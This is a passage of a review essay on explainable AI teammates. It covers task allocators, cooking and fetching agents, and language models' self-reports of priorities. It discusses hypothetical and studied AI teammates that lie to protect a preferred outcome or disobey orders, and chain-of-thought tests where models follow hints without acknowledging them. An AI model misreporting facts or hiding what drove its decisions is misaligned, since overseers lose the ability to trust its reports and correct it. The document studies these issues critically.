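In the 2020 study, 40 graduate students imagined writing a paper with a more senior student. AITA assigned the introduction and the main contribution to the participant and the literature review to the co-worker. Participants knew how burdensome each task would be for them but had only a rough idea of the co-worker's burden. Twenty-two called the allocation fair, 15 wanted the co-worker to write the introduction too, and 3 wanted the co-worker to take over the main contribution instead.

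The 18 objectors then saw a negotiation tree, and most found it understandable and moderately convincing. Six found it only slightly convincing or not convincing at all, mostly because they couldn't follow the cost calculations. Some thought AITA had ignored the quality of the paper, although the tree included it.

A second study put 38 students in two other scenarios, cooking a restaurant meal and dividing up a class project. About 85% called AITA's allocation fair in each. The few who objected, roughly six people in the first scenario and five in the second, rated three explanations from 1 to 5. One merely told them that their proposal would be unacceptable to others and bad for the team. Another listed everyone's costs for every allocation. The third was the negotiation tree. The average ratings come from a short 2023 paper by the same researchers, *‘Why didn’t you allocate this task to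 them?’*

| Explanation | Understandable (cooking / project) | Convincing (cooking / project) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 4.5 / 4.4 | 2.33 / 2.8 |
| List of all costs | 4.3 / 4.2 | 4 / 3.4 |
| Negotiation tree | 4.5 / 3.8 | 4 / 4.4 |

The 2024 paper concludes that the tree was the most convincing. Its test shows that the three explanations differed ($p = 0.001$), but it used only 27 ratings and treated them as independent, although each objector rated all three explanations. The paper does not report a separate test comparing the tree with the list of costs, and the two tied in the cooking scenario. The ratings mainly support the conclusion that people want some reason beyond a bare refusal.

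The high fairness ratings are also less reassuring than they look. When the 22 students in the first study explained why they had accepted the allocation, most had overestimated how much work the literature review would be for their co-worker. Some might have objected if they had known the true figure. Similarly, in simulations by Zahedi and colleagues, people who overestimated how much work tasks would be for their colleagues had no objections, while those who underestimated it objected more and needed longer explanations. A team leader who counts complaints to check whether the workload is fair would miss the people who overestimate their colleagues' work.

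All of this was role play, too. The participants picked their objections from a short list and didn't have to do the work afterwards.

### Showing one colleague another's costs

Maya's tree also shows her that the report would take Tom twice as long as it would take her. Zahedi and colleagues consider this a benefit because it corrects her mistaken picture of the team, and they show the true costs only for allocations in the tree. Tom may object, since his hours could reflect dyslexia or a sick child at home, and he never agreed to let AITA use them to persuade Maya.

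One alternative is to report only a total. In *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023) answer an objection by solving the problem again with the person's wish as a requirement. In their example, Alice asks why her bed didn't get a place in a shared depot. She values her bed at 2, but including it would mean removing Bob's, which he values at 4. The full explanation gives both values, while the abstract one says only that the team would lose 2 units. That total hides less than it appears to, because Alice can add it to her own value. If she and Bob are the only people using the depot, the sum is his rating.

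Rachmut and colleagues found that people preferred shorter explanations, so one version of their program lists the alternative's costs from the largest down and stops once their total matches the cost of the original. This reveals fewer colleagues' costs, but the first one listed comes from the conflict that counts most against the request. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (2019) suggests generalised statements about other people's preferences. "Most of the team would find the report slower to write than you do" would protect Tom's privacy in a team of twelve, but not in a team of two.

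If AITA hides the figures, Maya can't see that it has put Tom down for 6 hours, so she can't point out that this is wrong. A reasonable compromise would be for AITA to ask Tom to confirm his own figure whenever somebody's objection depends on it, and to tell Maya only whether the allocation has changed.

### From a simulated negotiation to a real one

In the published system, an objection never changes the allocation. Suppose Maya is right about the draft, and Tom could finish the report in an hour. AITA would still build its tree with the old figure of 6 and tell her that she is better off with her current allocation. If it reran the whole negotiation with the new figure, it would give Tom the report and Maya the ropes, and the team would finish the work in 6 hours instead of 7.

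Maya would then have 5 hours of work instead of 3, so she might keep the next such fact to herself. An allocator that learns from objections therefore can't rely on people to volunteer what they know, particularly if they are as self-interested as they are in AITA's model. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2025) notes that most research on explaining how agents interact has covered cooperative settings, where this problem hardly comes up.

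In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Zahedi and colleagues suggest that AITA's proposal and explanation could start a conversation in which people reveal preferences they hadn't stated, but they leave this for later work. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) describes a program that does part of this. As new tasks arrive, the program uses what teammates say as uncertain evidence in deciding who should do them. It allocated tasks better than the programs it was compared with, and communication mattered more when it had less information. On the mountain, such a program could lower its estimate of Tom's hours because of Maya's remark about the draft, without treating the remark as certain.

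Even with better estimates, AITA would still be negotiating with itself. Maya also has no way to dispute the team's cost, which AITA treats as its own interest in the negotiation. Somebody chose to measure that cost in total hours rather than by the time until both jobs were done or the quality of the report, and that choice can change which allocation wins. In a real negotiation, Maya could challenge the choice, and Tom could speak for himself and make offers that aren't among the four allocations in the table. He might offer to write the report and dry the ropes, which would take him 10 hours, if Maya took his next two nights on call.

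## Experiments with AI teammates that explain themselves

The students who objected to AITA's allocations never had to do the work it assigned. In other experiments, people carried out a task with an AI teammate that explained itself as they worked, so researchers could measure the team's performance as well as people's ratings of the explanations.

### A cook that announces its next step

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) uses Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which a person and an agent share a small kitchen. They put onions in a pot, collect the soup and serve it, earning points as a team. Because there is a counter in the middle of the room, the two cooks tend to block each other unless they divide the work, ideally by passing things across the counter.

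The agent has two parts. A Manager selects one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and a Worker makes the moves. The agent explains itself by putting the Manager's current subtask into a template such as "Now I'll…" or "Excuse me, I want to…". The Manager's selection determines what the Worker does, so the explanation is faithful when the agent gives it. In a pilot test, constant announcements overwhelmed the players. The final version made announcements mainly when they might help with coordination, for instance when the person was in the agent's way or the agent switched subtasks, and at most once every six seconds.

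Thirty-eight people, most of them experienced gamers, each played four 80-second rounds. One group got no explanations, another read them at the bottom of the screen, and a third heard the same words from a synthetic voice.

| | No explanations | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Points gained per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

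The differences in score and improvement were not significant, and the study was too small to detect anything but large effects. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent faster. However, if the scores are averages over the four rounds, people with explanations were mostly catching up from a worse start. Straight lines through the scores would then rise from about 100 to 128 points for people with explanations, and from about 118 to 132 for people without them. The announcements may have distracted people at first, or the groups may have differed by chance. In an earlier Minecraft experiment that Fernandes and Sardinha describe, similar explanations helped novices but made experts perform worse.

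Of 13 ratings, only the felt bond differed significantly between groups after correction for the number of tests. People who heard the agent rated the bond lower than those who read its text or those whose agent was silent. The text and silent groups did not differ significantly on this rating.

### Why speech weakened the bond

Several players noticed that the agent didn't do what it had announced. One person in the text group wrote that it "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C". Someone in the speech group had expected to become more synchronised with the agent, but felt it blocked them more with every round.

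This happens because the Manager selects a subtask again at every step of the game. It learned by trial and error which one to select in each situation. At ten steps a second, it makes about 800 selections in a round, and a player could hear at most 14 of them. A person who hears "I'll get the soup" takes it as a promise for the next few seconds and walks off to do something else. But the Manager doesn't plan beyond the current step, so its next selection may be to fetch an onion. It also has no record of why it switched or which alternatives it considered, so it couldn't have explained the change if the player had asked.

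The Manager also doesn't model its partner as having intentions. It receives the person's position as an input, much as it receives the layout of the kitchen, so it can't detect the person's mistakes or propose that one of them cook while the other serves. One player complained that the agent could only guess what they wanted, and that they couldn't tell it to act differently. Another would have preferred the agent to say "Get out the way" rather than announce that it was trying to serve a plate.

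Fernandes and Sardinha argue that speech made the agent seem like a partner, so people held it to what it said. The comments fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it, since all three groups played with the same inconsistent agent. Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the game, so comparing speech with text partly compares explanations people heard with ones they missed. The voice also came from each player's own browser, and some people may simply have disliked it. A better test would keep the voice and change the Manager so that it finished what it announced.

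Fernandes and Sardinha recommend building such a Manager and adding a model of the human partner. Commitment has a drawback, because an agent that has promised to collect the soup should still change course if its partner gets there first. People usually deal with this by saying what would change their plans. If the mountain planner reported that it would hold the drone until the ground party reached the ridge, unless the weather worsened sooner, the coordinator could plan her own work around that and object to the condition before it mattered.

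Even then, she would know only what the planner intended to do. The cooking agent announces a subtask but not what it passed over to do it, so its announcements don't reveal its priorities.

### Showing people what the agent believes about them

An agent can also report what it thinks its teammate is trying to do. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested this in a tool-fetching game. A person controls a worker who has to reach one of several numbered stations. An AI fetcher has to bring the right tool there, but doesn't know which station the worker is heading for. The team's score is the number of steps until the fetcher joins the worker, so the person should take a short route that also makes the destination obvious.

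The fetcher keeps a probability for each station. If the worker moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales them all to sum to 1. Suppose four stations start at 25% each and the worker's first step leads away from two of them. Those two drop to about 2% each, and the other two rise to about 48%. The fetcher can't tell which of the likelier two is the worker's goal, so it moves in a direction that suits both, or waits if there isn't one. After two more steps that point to only one station, that station passes the 95% threshold and the fetcher moves to suit that station alone.

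Amitai and colleagues recruited 313 people online and analysed results from 279. Some could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, some had to press a button to see them, and the rest couldn't see them at all. Everyone played each of four scenarios three times.

Seeing the fetcher's beliefs did not measurably change the number of steps ($p = .965$) or the time people took ($p = .928$), nor did it significantly increase their mental workload. With this many participants, a large average benefit in steps or time would probably have shown up.

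The evidence that sharing beliefs improves people's perception of the collaboration is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Ratings of satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups ($p = .11$). The claim is based on people's written comments, which Amitai and colleagues sorted into themes with ChatGPT before the first author checked the result. In the group without access to the fetcher's beliefs, 36% described being confused by its behaviour. In the group that always saw its beliefs, 49% described deliberately trying to influence it, for example by coaxing it towards a particular toolbox. Yet 45% of the people with the button complained that the fetcher was inefficient or unresponsive.

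In the scout experiment, by contrast, explanations did help people teach the robots their priorities. The results may differ because the fetcher's beliefs were easier to guess. It follows a simple rule about directions, and a person who watches it wait can often tell that it is undecided. The person can also correct it only by continuing to walk, which they would do anyway. Disclosure is likely to help more when the person can't work out the agent's beliefs from its behaviour and has something useful to do with the information.

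### Operators with a second plan to choose

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) describes the experiment by Mercado and colleagues whose results the National Academies committee cited. The experiment meets both conditions better than the two games do. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan as best and another as second best. Each person completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent.

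As transparency increased, performance and trust rose, but people's workload and response times did not. Earlier research had found that transparency usually increased either workload or response time.

The operators had to decide whether to accept the agent's plan, and they had an alternative. If the agent's reasoning ignored something the commander wanted, they had a reason to consider the second plan. A player in Overcooked who hears that the agent is fetching an onion has nothing to approve or reject. The mountain coordinator's position is closer to the operators', at least while she has time to read. The commander's intent also includes priorities, so the agent may have made some of its mistakes by failing to rank them correctly. The published summary doesn't separate these from factual mistakes.

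### When an AI teammate disobeys or lies

In all these experiments the agent was trying to help. In *I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (2024), Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues asked 156 people recruited online to judge scenarios in which a teammate did something objectionable. The teammate was either a person or an AI system, and either explained the action or didn't.

An explanation raised trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed a human's order, but lowered trust in one that had lied to a human. The participants' gender and ethical outlook also affected their judgements.

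The difference may arise because people can check an explanation for disobedience, while an explanation for a lie casts doubt on everything else the speaker has said. Suppose the mountain planner refuses an order to launch and reports that the ground party may need the drone. The coordinator can ask the ground party. But if the planner had told her that the battery was flat, and later explained that it lied to protect the reserve, she would learn both how it ranks the goals and that it will misreport facts to get the outcome it prefers. She could no longer rely on its probability estimates or battery readings, so she would have no sound basis for disputing its choice.

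A team is better off knowing that a member lies, so the loss of trust is not a defect in the explanation. An explanation that restored trust in a liar would be dangerous, which is one reason not to judge explanations by how much trust they produce.

In a smaller study of refusal, *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) described two warehouse robots to volunteers from two US Navy research centres and analysed 55 people's answers. Both robots receive an order to put down a pallet where it would block an emergency exit. One obeys, while the other apologises and says that it can't because blocking the exit would violate safety regulations.

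| Rating | Obedient robot | Robot that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its performance (0 to 5) | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Trust in its morals (0 to 5) | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Willingness to rely on it (1 to 7) | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| "Trustworthy" (0 to 5) | 2.84 | 3.75 |

All four differences were significant. People also rated the robot that refused as slightly less predictable, by 0.76 of a step on an 11-step scale. Briggs and Wasylyshyn treat this as a drawback of disobedience, and they had found a similar one before. But answers varied so much that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. People wanted to monitor both robots about equally.

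The robot always gave a reason when it refused, so the study can't separate the effect of the refusal from that of the explanation. On one of the trust scales, the disobedient robot's biggest advantages were in providing appropriate information and giving feedback, which suggests that much of the difference in trust came from the explanation. Zhang's experiment, which compared disobedience with and without an explanation, supports this.

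Participants also knew that the robot was right. Briggs and Wasylyshyn point out that a robot that sometimes refuses without good reason, or overlooks a real hazard, might lose more trust than one that always obeys. Hardly anyone thinks a pallet matters more than an emergency exit. The worker in the story had presumably not noticed the exit, so the robot was correcting an oversight. People find it harder to accept a refusal based on priorities they reject. Briggs and Wasylyshyn cite a 2023 study by Malle and Phillips in which trust depended on whether the robot's decision matched the person's moral position.

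### How an agent comes to refuse

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) compares a useful refusal to a guide dog's learned disobedience when its handler gives a clearly unsafe command. The paper places AI teammates on a scale from pure obedience to full autonomy, where an agent can generate and revise its own goals.

An agent that can reject an order needs to treat the order as a goal it may or may not adopt. In *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues consider agents that can drop, change and add goals as they work, and list six good reasons for such an agent to reject a goal. The last column of the table sorts these reasons by what a teammate would need to check or dispute.

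| Reason for refusing | Example | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows something the person doesn't | It stops carrying a box because there is an obstacle behind the person | A fact |
| The goal is out of reach | Its battery is too low | Its abilities |
| Two teammates want different things | It is taking pictures for a supervisor when someone else asks it to move an obstacle | A ranking of goals |
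| The goal conflicts with its ethics | Somebody orders it to harm a person | A rule, or a strong preference |
| The goal breaks a limit on the task | The delivery address is outside the permitted area | A rule, or a preference |
| Meeting the goal would be dangerous | A car could arrive on time only by driving off-road | A trade-off between speed and safety |

In one common design, the agent compares what it observes with what it expected from its plan. When the two differ, it looks for a cause, may form a new goal, and then chooses which goal to pursue. If it keeps a record of these steps, it can answer questions by working back through them. If a teammate asks why it adopted a new goal, it might report first that there was an obstacle, then that the obstacle made the seventh action in its plan fail, and finally that it had chosen that plan because it was efficient. The cooking agent in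 Overcooked keeps no such record.

Dannenhauer and colleagues use a delivery drone to illustrate the kind of answers they want. A remote operator tells the drone to deliver a package and come back. The direct route crosses a lake, so the drone takes a longer one. The operator, who doesn't know that the drone avoids flying over water, asks why, and it answers that flying over the water is too dangerous.

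In another version, a fire blocks the way round the lake. The drone turns back and goes round the other side to deliver the package, but then finds that it only has enough fuel to return over the water. It flies over the lake and explains that its desire to return home outweighed its preference for avoiding water.

The two answers describe the same preference, but only the second shows how the drone ranks its priorities. "Too dangerous" sounds like a fact, or like a limit the drone would never cross. An operator who believed it might check the wind speed over the lake or stop arguing. The drone's behaviour in the second version shows that danger was one consideration among several and mattered less than running out of fuel. A more honest first answer would have been that the drone preferred a longer flight to the risk of crossing water. The operator could then have said that this package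 was urgent enough to justify the risk.

In the last version, the drone comes across a car crash, abandons the delivery and airlifts a driver to hospital. It explains that it is programmed to prevent loss of life and that the injuries looked serious. The operator can question that priority and that estimate separately, but it is too late for her to act on either, because Dannenhauer and colleagues assume for simplicity that she asks after the mission. They suggest that an agent could explain itself during the mission, as soon as it realises that its behaviour will look strange. That might invite questions about every small deviation, but it would stop misunderstandings from accumulating until the operator decides that the drone is unreliable and stops using it.

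Dannenhauer and colleagues wrote these dialogues as examples and didn't test them with people. They knew of no earlier planning agent that could both reject a goal and explain why. They leave open how an agent should use the measurements it makes while comparing goals. Those measurements would show the operator how close the decision was, which the drone's answers don't.

### Arguing with a tool and arguing with a teammate

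Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, propose that the course of a disagreement with an AI system depends on the person's mental model of it. Someone who sees the system as an advanced tool will dispute its methods, such as which formula it uses or how heavily it weighs a piece of evidence. Someone who sees it as a humanlike teammate is more likely to dispute its account of what is happening and why, and may take the disagreement personally. Who has the final say needn't depend on whether people call the system a tool or a teammate.

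They illustrate the first kind of dispute with phishing emails. A spelling mistake or a faked sender address is a cue that an email may be a fraud, and a person and a program might weigh the cues differently. Let $x_j$ be 1 if cue $j$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and let $h_j$ and $a_j$ be the weights that the human and the AI system give it. If each adds up the weights of the cues that are present, their scores differ by

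$$H - A = \sum_j (h_j - a_j)\,x_j.$$

Suppose the person gives spelling and the address a weight of 0.5 each, while the program gives spelling 0.2 and the address 0.8. They will agree about an email with both faults. But the person will score a badly spelled email from a genuine address 0.5 and the program will score it 0.2, entirely because they weight spelling differently. The Brunswik Lens Model, a standard method in research on judgement, compares such weights with how well each cue predicts the outcome. Showing both sides their weights lets them discuss this specific difference, and past emails can show whose weights are more accurate.

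Matthews and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a parole board. Its members may imagine that a released prisoner will live with a supportive family and find work, or that he will go back to old friends who deal drugs. Such stories draw on evidence, but they are about a particular person and a chain of causes, so listing weights doesn't address them. When people see a machine as a teammate, a disagreement between stories can become a conflict about the team itself. A human leader may feel that a robot is taking over her role or ignoring her contribution. Settling this takes dialogue and trust in the robot's intentions as well as its competence.

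The system's design influences which mental model people adopt. Numerical displays encourage people to see the system as a tool, while a humanlike body or voice encourages them to see it as a teammate. People who treat a capable partner as a tool may never discuss its reasons with it, and people who think too highly of a teammate may accept whatever it tells them.

Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary, and there is little evidence for its central claim. In their threat-detection task, people combined what they saw with reports from a human or AI partner fairly rationally, though they gave too little weight to some of the partner's reports. Another study found that people's trust in a security robot that analyses physical evidence, such as chemical traces, is partly separate from their trust in one that judges suspects' behaviour. Neither result shows that the same disagreement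 unfolds differently depending on how people see the machine. A companion paper by Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, in *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise*, proposes using immersive simulations and natural dialogue to study clashes between stories.

The theory also fits the Overcooked results a little too easily. Under the theory, a voice should make an agent seem more human, and people who then expected a teammate would be disappointed by its broken promises. But people who heard the voice tended to rate the agent as less humanlike than the other groups did, though the difference was not significant. Matthews and colleagues allow for this too, because they say poor social skills can destroy the impression of humanity. To test the theory, someone would have to predict which effect will be stronger before running the experiment.

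Conflicts over priorities don't fit fully on either side. They can look like technical disputes because the mountain planner's ranking is a pair of weights, like the weights on spelling and sender address. A coordinator who treats the planner as a tool might ask for more data, although no record of past searches can show that it gives the reserve too much weight.

If she treats the planner as a teammate, she might object with a story: the walker was tired, he would have followed the stream down into the second valley, and the planner has given up on him. Its reply would need to use what she knows about the stream and also answer her complaint that it has given up on him, so revised odds or sympathy alone would not be enough.

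## Language models that report their own priorities

A language model could produce both parts of such a reply. If the coordinator then asked how much the reserve matters compared with the search, the model would also produce a fluent answer, perhaps "about twice as much".

Sukkerd's delivery robot could look up such a number in its cost function. A language model that makes the decision itself, rather than translating for a planner as in Fouilhé's system, has no list of priority weights to look up. It generates a statement about its priorities the same way it generates any other text, and the statement may have little to do with what drove the choice.

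### Asking a model for its weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested such statements by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini priorities that the researchers already knew. They created 100 characters, each choosing between two options of the same kind, such as condos for Macbeth or refrigerators for Thor. Each character's options always differed on the same five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one per attribute. They rescaled the attributes so that different units were comparable, and the character picked the option with the higher weighted sum.

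The researchers then fine-tuned both models, meaning they trained them further, on 50 example choices per character. No example mentioned a weight. To see what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices per character and calculated the weights that best explained those choices. These weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the priorities.

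Next, the researchers asked the models to imagine making further choices and to report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They averaged ten reports per character and compared the averages with the weights estimated from the earlier choices.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
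| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A model could score well here without knowing anything about its own decisions, for instance by guessing what most people want in a condo. Random weights make that guess useless, since Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. A model might also infer its weights from choices it had just made, so the researchers put each choice and each report in a separate conversation. Common sense could still predict part of a model's behaviour if fine-tuning had left some of its original preferences in place. The researchers therefore put the same questions to the original models, whose answers had almost no relation to the fine-tuned models' weights.

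The researchers trained the models to report their weights by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. They then swapped the halves. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, so they must have become better at reporting weights they had learned only from choices.

### What a correlation of 0.54 is worth

Squaring 0.54 gives 0.29, so GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its actual weights. After training in self-report, the figure was about 55%. A teammate might care more about how often the reports put two attributes in the right order. If weights and reports both followed bell curves, the probability would be

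$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

which is 68% for a correlation of 0.54 and 77% for 0.74. The real weights didn't follow a bell curve, so these are rough figures, but they show that the untrained reports were a good deal better than a coin toss and still wrong about nearly one pair in three.

A correlation also misses some errors. Suppose a model's actual weights on three attributes are 60, 40 and 20, and it reports 80, 60 and 40. The correlation is 1, but the first attribute counts three times as much as the third, while the report implies it counts only twice as much. A coordinator who used the report to bargain over minutes of battery would start from the wrong trade-off between attributes.

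In the third experiment, the models chose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean picking a cereal, without any training on those characters' choices. Self-report training improved their reports about these choices too. This is the most encouraging result for a team, because nobody will have trained known weights into the model it works with. It is also the least well controlled, because a model's idea of what Jean Valjean wants probably comes from common sense, which the model could also use to answer a question about the weights. The training may also have taught the models to use the scale from −100 to 100 better.

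Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on the choices might have taught the models a matching self-description as a side effect. They add that people also report their own weights imperfectly, with a best published correlation of about 0.80 between reported and actual weights.

The models were choosing on behalf of Macbeth rather than for themselves. This is about right for the mountain team, even if it might seem a weakness, because a planner that applies the incident commander's ranking is also choosing on someone else's behalf. The coordinator wants to know which ranking the planner is using.

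### Good choices with bad reports

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), which shares an author with the original study, repeated the test on newer open models. The researchers trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 100 characters' choices. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report the weights behind its choices accurately. For the 4-billion and 8-billion models, reported and actual weights were negatively correlated, so their reports tended to be the wrong way round. The researchers can't yet explain this.

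A better-tuned version of the largest model made accurate choices long before it gave accurate reports. Early in training, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Three times as far into training, the first correlation was 0.92 and the second was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. These figures are averages over characters, so they aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-4o. A team that tested only the model's choices at the early point would have found it competent and might have trusted its explanations, which were mostly wrong.

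The researchers also tried two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. Across 15 training runs, only runs with the larger model combined good choices with accurate reports. The other runs with good choices scored 0.3 or less on their reports. Gemma's reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor, whereas Qwen's had improved later. Current models therefore seem able to report their priorities accurately, but this depends on model size and training details, and a user can't infer it from good decisions.

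*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) distinguishes monitoring a decision as it happens from having stored knowledge about oneself. Plunkett's results are compatible with either, so an accurate report may not show that a model monitored its decision. The difference would matter on the mountain, because stored knowledge can be true in general but false about a particular decision. A person may usually put safety first but not have done so in the decision she just made, particularly if her priorities change with the situation.

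### Naming the main reason

Teammates are more likely to ask what mattered most than to ask for five numbers. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) examines how models answer that question. The models chose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients stick to the treatment. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model picked one and named the attribute that mattered most to its choice. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

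From 400 such problems, they estimated how much each attribute contributed to a model's choices. These estimates predicted its choices on new problems 80% of the time, so the choices weren't arbitrary. The model named the largest estimated contributor in only 61% of cases. In some of the mismatches, the top two contributors were close. The model named the wrong attribute 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two were closest, compared with 11% where they were furthest apart.

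Freedman and Toni tested which account was better by deleting one attribute from the problem in 314 mismatches. Deleting the attribute their estimates had identified changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, and deleting the one the model had named changed it in 36%. This suggests the named attributes had some influence, but usually not the most.

Part of the disagreement may come from the question. The estimates measure each goal's contribution, which, like the credit in a feature attribution, depends on both the goal's weight and how much the options differ on it. A model may therefore correctly name its highest priority and still fail the test. The coordinator could avoid this confusion by asking separately how much each goal counts in general and how far apart the options are on each.

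On every topic, extended reasoning helped three of the four models name the right attribute. GPT-5-mini did best, scoring 85% on policy choices. The fourth, Ministral, got worse, though its reasoning version is a separately trained model.

### Stated values and chosen actions

People also ask models about values in general terms, such as whether loyalty matters. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' answers with the actions they picked in 132 scenarios, one for each pairing of 12 countries with 11 topics such as work and religion. For each of 56 values, a model first stated whether it agreed with the value and later chose between an action that expressed it and one that opposed it. The statement and the action disagreed in 14% (GPT-4o) to 19% (GPT-3.5-turbo) of cases, depending on the model. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty in American religious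 life, then chose to criticise fellow believers in public.

The paper describes the gap between statements and actions as alarming, largely because of the F1 scores. GPT-3.5-turbo has an F1 score of only 0.18, even though its statements and actions matched in 81% of cases. The F1 score here counts success only on the values that a model rejected, which were a minority. The match rate errs in the other direction and makes models look too consistent. If 75% of the answers in each task were "agree" and the two tasks were unrelated, the answers would still match 62.5% of the time. The models did clearly better than that, but a mismatch in one of every six or seven cases is common enough to matter.

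Some of the mismatches also depend on how the researchers labelled the actions. For example, one model rejected "social power" at work in India, then picked the action of someone who makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Shen and colleagues label this action dominance, but many readers would call it project management.

The size of the gap between a model's stated priorities and its choices depends on which answers the model may give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons between values and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to pick a side every time, the two rankings often disagreed. When models could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions, the rankings based on their remaining answers matched their choices much better. For Llama-3.1-405B,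 the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

"It depends" may be the most honest answer to whether lives outrank aircraft, but it is of little use to the coordinator unless the model also lists the factors it depends on. Forcing a choice, however, makes a weak preference look firm. Mahajan and colleagues describe a similar effect in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues. Models in that study shifted from "protective" to "personal" values when they no longer had to choose between two options.

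A user can try to close the gap by writing the ranking into the model's instructions. When Mahajan's team did this with each model's own stated ranking, the effect was inconsistent, and the Claude models' choices matched their stated ranking less well than before. In Liu's study, such instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values to rank and by about 4% with six. The instructions might therefore work better for a coordinator with only two goals to rank, but she would still need to check the model's choices.

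The 16 values came from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how the developers' models should behave. Such documents don't settle every conflict between the values they list. Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2025 stress test that found contradictions and ambiguities in developers' specifications, and found that models following the same specification resolved conflicts differently. A model that defends a choice by citing its developer's rules hasn't necessarily disclosed a ranking of values, because the rules may not contain one.

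### Priorities that move with the situation

Newer models show a similar gap between general statements and concrete cases. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a standard questionnaire about human values and then 1,440 questions about specific conflicts, such as national security versus privacy. In the concrete cases, all ten models gave more priority to tradition and the welfare of people close to them than they had in the questionnaire. Nine gave less to conformity and power, and eight gave less to everyone's welfare. Under time pressure and high stakes, models gave more priority to security and achieving goals.

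The questionnaire never asked the models to give up one value for another, so the shift may partly reflect the change in format. A second limitation is that another language model, GPT-4o, scored the answers, although its scores agreed with those of human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Even so, a rescue team shouldn't assume that when the weather worsens, a model will apply the priorities it stated in a calm briefing.

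In all these tests a model only describes what it would do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead reports a test in which twenty models from ten providers chose between tasks and then had to carry out the ones they chose. The models had similar preferences. Choices with consequences are better evidence than answers to a questionnaire, though it isn't obvious how an unwelcome task would be bad for a language model.

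### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text is an accurate record of the decision, researchers ask a question and add a hint that points to a particular answer. They look for cases in which the hint changes the model's answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. Earlier tests found rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The best models have improved on those rates, but the range is so wide that a buyer learns very little from knowing that a model shows its reasoning.

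Many products display only the final answer, so a teammate may not see the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that models following a misleading hint mention it more often in their hidden reasoning than in their answer. If so, a teammate who sees only the answer is less likely to learn about the hint. The paper also cites work on models that settle on an answer early but keep producing reasoning, so the later steps can't have led to the decision.

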